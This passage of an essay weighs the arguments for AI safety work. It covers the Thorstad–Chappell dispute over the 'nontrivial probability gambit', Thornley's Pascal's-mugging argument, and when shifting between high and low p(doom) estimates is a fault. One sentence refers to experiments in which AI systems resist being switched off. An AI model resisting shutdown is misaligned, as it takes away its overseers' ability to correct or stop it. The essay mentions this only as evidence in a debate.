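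The commenter's point about incentives is stronger. A gambler who is too confident about a football match loses money, whereas people who say that everyone underestimates p(doom) are asking for resources now and don't expect to be alive to collect any winnings if they are right. This incentive is a reason to discount high estimates somewhat, but it was just as strong in 2002, so it can't explain a rise in those estimates.

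### Is a 1% chance enough?

In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, from December 2025, the philosopher David Thorstad discusses the probability of a vast future rather than the probability of catastrophe. The low-probability argument depends on strong claims about that future, such as the time of perils hypothesis. Thorstad considers these claims implausible to begin with and thinks nobody has offered enough evidence for them. Some longtermists reply that such a claim must deserve a probability of at least 1% or so, and that 1% of an astronomical value is still astronomical. Thorstad calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit".

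One of his examples comes from Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*. Chappell, also a philosopher, argues that a single credible scenario with very high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high. Suppose a model with a probability of 99% values a project at 1 unit, and a rival model with a probability of 1% values it at a million. The expected value is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ 10,001,

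and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely model. To show that the expected stakes are low, Chappell writes, a critic has to establish that the scenario most favorable to longtermism is "not just unlikely, but vanishingly so".

Thorstad replies that anyone can name scenarios with enormous stakes. In his "time of carols", everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. In another scenario, a dictator named Carol tortures all living beings for a very long time. Thorstad thinks the right response is to argue that these scenarios are implausible, rather than to give each a probability of 1% and then invent a kindly dictator to cancel out Carol. He wouldn't hesitate to put the time of carols below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Most detailed claims about the distant future must have very low probabilities because they exclude one another, so at most a hundred of them could have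 a probability of 1% each.

A commenter illustrated the danger of giving every model a respectable share with an example from physics. Gravity weakens with the square of distance, so the correct exponent is −2. Suppose 60% of a group of seven-year-olds choose −2, 20% choose −20 and 20% choose −200. If someone uses those shares as probabilities, the average exponent is

0.6 × (−2) + 0.2 × (−20) + 0.2 × (−200) = −45.2,

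which is nowhere near the truth. The wildest model dominates the average, so the weight it gets has to come from evidence.

### The cost of repeating the argument

The gambit also becomes weaker with each use. Longtermists may need it to defend claims about the time of perils, the size of the future population and fanaticism, and the claim that helping future people outweighs other duties. If these claims are independent, and safety work has no special value unless all of them are true, giving a claim a 1% probability divides the expected benefit by 100 each time.

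Greaves and MacAskill's figures show how many times longtermists can use this gambit before malaria nets do better. With 10²⁴ future lives, $100 of AI safety work saves 40 trillion times as many lives as the same amount spent on nets. Each use of the gambit divides that advantage by 100, so it falls to 40 times after six uses, and the nets do better after a seventh. With 10¹⁸ future lives the nets do better after four uses, and with 10¹⁴ after two. Greaves and MacAskill present 10²⁴ as an average over many scenarios, so it already allows for some of these doubts, and counting those again would be unfair. With Bostrom's 10⁵² lives, longtermists could use the gambit many more times.

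Repeated use also makes it harder to stay above a threshold for ignoring small probabilities. If $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, five further conditions with a probability of 1% each reduce the chance of an astronomical payoff to 1 in a quadrillion. That is still above Bradley Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, but a sixth such condition would bring it below. An argument that safety work overrides other moral duties allows even fewer uses, because the work must be much better than the alternatives, not just slightly better.

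### Chappell's reply

Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. He said that his 1% was only an illustration and that he was not trying to persuade anyone who considers the probability of the time of perils negligible. He was correcting an error about expected value, which is to pick the model that seems most likely and calculate as if it were certainly true. It seemed to him that Thorstad had made this error in an earlier paper, which called the time of perils "probably false" and concluded that high risk may count against the overwhelming importance of reducing it. Chappell's original post had also made an exception for cases where an opposite scenario cancels out the high stakes, but he did not think the time of carols was remotely as credible as the time of perils.

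Another commenter explained that the comparison seems unfair because nobody is working toward an eternity of carols, while many people want to avoid disasters and will probably keep trying to. Their efforts give humanity some chance of becoming safer. This is an argument for a higher probability, as Thorstad had asked for, but it is too general to show whether the probability should be 1% or 0.001%.

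A reader of Chappell's post tried to show that believers in a long future are as overconfident as their critics. Someone who gives the time of perils a 10% chance seems more reasonable than someone who gives it 10⁻²⁰. But the believer also has to think that extinction in, for example, the 100th century is almost impossible if humanity gets that far. The reader later withdrew the objection after finding a way around it. Suppose the risk of extinction in century N is 1/N, starting with the second century. It is then still 1% in the 100th century and 0.1% in the 1,000th. The chance of surviving through century N is

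1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (N − 1)/N = 1/N,

and the expected number of centuries is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …,

a sum that grows without limit.

Someone who believes in a vast future therefore doesn't have to be extremely confident about any particular century in the near future. But the sum grows so slowly that the first million centuries add up to only about 14. For the total to be astronomical, the risk must keep falling for far longer than a hundred million years, and Thorstad can reasonably ask for evidence that it will.

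Chappell is right that a "probably false" scenario can still have high expected stakes, and Thorstad is right that calling a scenario possible does not show that its probability is 1%. They still disagree about who has to supply the missing argument. Thorstad thinks that a strong claim without evidence should start with a negligible probability. Chappell answers that people reasonably differ about which claims are strong, and that anyone who wants to change another person's mind has to give them a reason.

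### The coin-flipping God

In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026), Elliott Thornley, co-author of the cost-benefit analysis for governments, argues that both sides make another mistake. Thornley imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time, sending everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is one chance in a bajillion that he can do it, but he reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people.

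An advocate can't answer the charge of Pascal's mugging just by citing a high p(doom). A stranger who asks for your wallet to reduce the chance of hell could likewise say that this isn't a Pascal's mugging, since the chance of hell is 50%. The baseline risk would be very high, but your wallet would make almost no difference to it. The advocate's answer also needs the premise that, if the risk is high, the person deciding whether to help has a fair chance of reducing it.

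Thornley thinks the critics are also wrong, because an individual's chance of averting catastrophe isn't that small. The outcome is still open, and Thornley's readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. That closeness is weak support, since many people are as close to a president and few have ever influenced one. Estimates like Wiblin's are better support, although they include guesses. Thornley agreed with a reader that people going into AI safety should also consider the chance that they cause a catastrophe.

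Readers of Thornley's post objected that the debate is usually about what society or the US government should do, not about one person's career. The missing premise is much more plausible for governments, because they could clearly affect how companies develop AI. Thornley accepted this, and said that people make the mistake when they use a high p(doom) to reassure individuals who worry about being mugged into working on AI safety.

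Another reader argued, as others have about seat belts, that small contributions aren't Pascalian if they add up. Suppose 10,000 people together lower the risk by one percentage point. Each lowers it by only one in a million on average, but together they save 80 million lives in expectation. *Pascal's Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs* likewise argues that any large project that either succeeds or fails will have a small chance of success per unit of effort, and that it resembles Pascal's wager only if its whole route to success is improbable.

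But adding up contributions doesn't settle what an individual should give up. One forum commenter estimated that a person working on AI safety typically lowers existential risk by 50 in a million or less, and still considered it Pascalian to spend a career on it. Someone replied that people would enter a favorable lottery with a 1 in 20,000 chance of winning. The commenter answered that it depends on how much time is required, since voting takes an hour and a career takes decades. At 1 in 20,000, the expected benefit is 400,000 lives. People who agree on that number can still disagree about whether to spend a career on work that will almost certainly make no difference.

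### What critics mean by "Pascalian"

The post that began the same forum discussion suggests that some skeptics who call safety work Pascalian object to changing laws on the basis of beliefs with no empirical record, rather than to acting on small probabilities. They see a similarity to Pascal's original wager, which was an argument for believing in God without any evidence that God exists. When an advocate replies that the probability is really 10%, these skeptics ask where the 10% came from. If the advocate names Hinton or Bengio, they suspect that such people are helping companies get favorable regulation.

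Raising an estimate doesn't answer the objection that it is unsupported. A well-supported chance of one in a million, like the chance of a large asteroid impact, is a better reason to act than a 10% chance that someone made up. This objection also differs from the one about Pascal's mugging, which is that the probability is tiny. Skeptics who mean that an estimate is unsupported would be easier to answer if they said so, because advocates could then offer evidence, such as experiments in which AI systems resist being switched off, instead of a list of worried scientists.

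Other critics do mean a small probability, but a different one from the probability advocates defend. A commenter on Brennan's essay said that the doubtful number is the chance that the future will contain septillions of people. A high p(doom) lowers that chance, because a vast future requires humanity to survive. If there is only one period of danger, the effect is modest, since raising the risk from 10% to 20% lowers the chance of survival from 90% to 80%. If the danger returns every century, as in Thorstad's model, a high risk makes a vast future almost impossible. High estimates of p(doom) therefore strengthen the high-probability argument but can weaken the low-probability one.

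### When a shift is a fault

There is nothing wrong with having two arguments for the same conclusion. A person may refuse to smoke because it causes cancer and because it is expensive, and proving that cigarettes are cheap would not refute the point about cancer. The two arguments for safety work are not fully independent, though, because both fail if the work doesn't lower the risk at all.

It is also fair to ask whether a conclusion would survive a lower probability. Engineers and economists call this sensitivity analysis, and Bostrom did it by following 25% with 1%. Suppose $1 billion of research would remove a thousandth of the risk. If the risk is 10%, the research saves 800,000 people alive today in expectation, at $1,250 each. If the risk is 0.1%, it saves 8,000 people at $125,000 each. The US government values a life at $14.2 million, so by its standards the research is worth funding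 in both cases. For a donor who could save a life with malaria nets for $5,500, the research is worth funding only if the risk is 10%. An advocate who wants that donor's money at 0.1% has to count future generations too, and should acknowledge that the argument has changed.

Shifting between high and low probabilities is a fault when no single set of assumptions supports the conclusion. One can check by fixing the risk, the share of it that the measure would remove, the people who count, and the measure's cost throughout the argument. Combining the probability from one argument with the stakes from the other often fails this test. Suppose an advocate multiplies a 10% risk by 10²⁴ future lives. If the risk stays at 10% every century, humanity can expect only about nine more centuries, or 90 billion lives at 10 billion per century. To use both numbers, the advocate must argue that the risk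 will fall.

Advocates also err when they defend a low probability and then demand a measure that only a high one would justify. An advocate might get an audience to agree that the risk is at least 0.1% and then call for a ten-year halt, which at that level of risk would cause more deaths among people alive today than it could prevent. Bostrom avoids this in *Existential Risks*. He considers a 1% chance enough for "very serious attention", but defends a pre-emptive attack on another country only in an extreme case where inaction would lead to catastrophe "with high probability".

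Brennan's essay is a less clear case. Brennan quotes safety workers who put the risk between 10% and 99%, but estimates it at about 1%. Brennan thinks being unsure whether a technology will cause extinction justifies heavy-handed regulation, and wants a law against deploying advanced AI that nobody has verified to be aligned. If verification took three years and AI would halve annual deaths, the delay would lead to as many expected deaths among people alive today as an extinction risk of about 1.1%. That is more than Brennan's entire estimate of the risk, so justifying the law would require the safety workers' higher estimates or the value of future generations.

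Brennan could still defend the law without either, by assuming that AI will do less good. The essay predicts that AI will be much less effective in the physical world than in software. If AI reduced deaths by only 5%, removing about 11% of a 1% risk would be enough to justify the same delay. The essay doesn't make this argument. It compares AI to climate change, where waiting for certainty did great harm. That comparison supports acting early but doesn't show how strict the law should be.

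Among the skeptics, Thorstad's earlier paper fails the test if readers take "probably false" as a reason to dismiss the astronomical value of safety work. In the previous section's example, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth this century adds 20,000 centuries if the risk later falls to 1 in a million, and a tenth of a century if it never falls. If q is the probability that it falls, the expected gain is

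20,000 × q + 0.1 × (1 − q).

That comes to 2,000 centuries if q is 10%, 200 if q is 1%, and about 2 if q is 1 in 10,000. All of these values fit the description "probably false". The possibility of a safe future dominates the result unless q is below about 1 in 200,000, and the paper did not claim that q is that low.

In a comment on his essay, Thorstad said he leaves his own probabilities out of academic papers because the arguments there don't establish any particular number, and readers would rightly object. He also said that most of his academic readers already consider the claims highly improbable, and that a referee had once asked him to make his criticism stronger. That explains the wording "probably false", but someone who gives the time of perils a 1% chance already agrees that it is probably false, so the wording gives them no reason to change their estimate. In his December 2025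 essay, Thorstad goes further and argues that even a probability near 1 in 100,000 would need a supporting argument.
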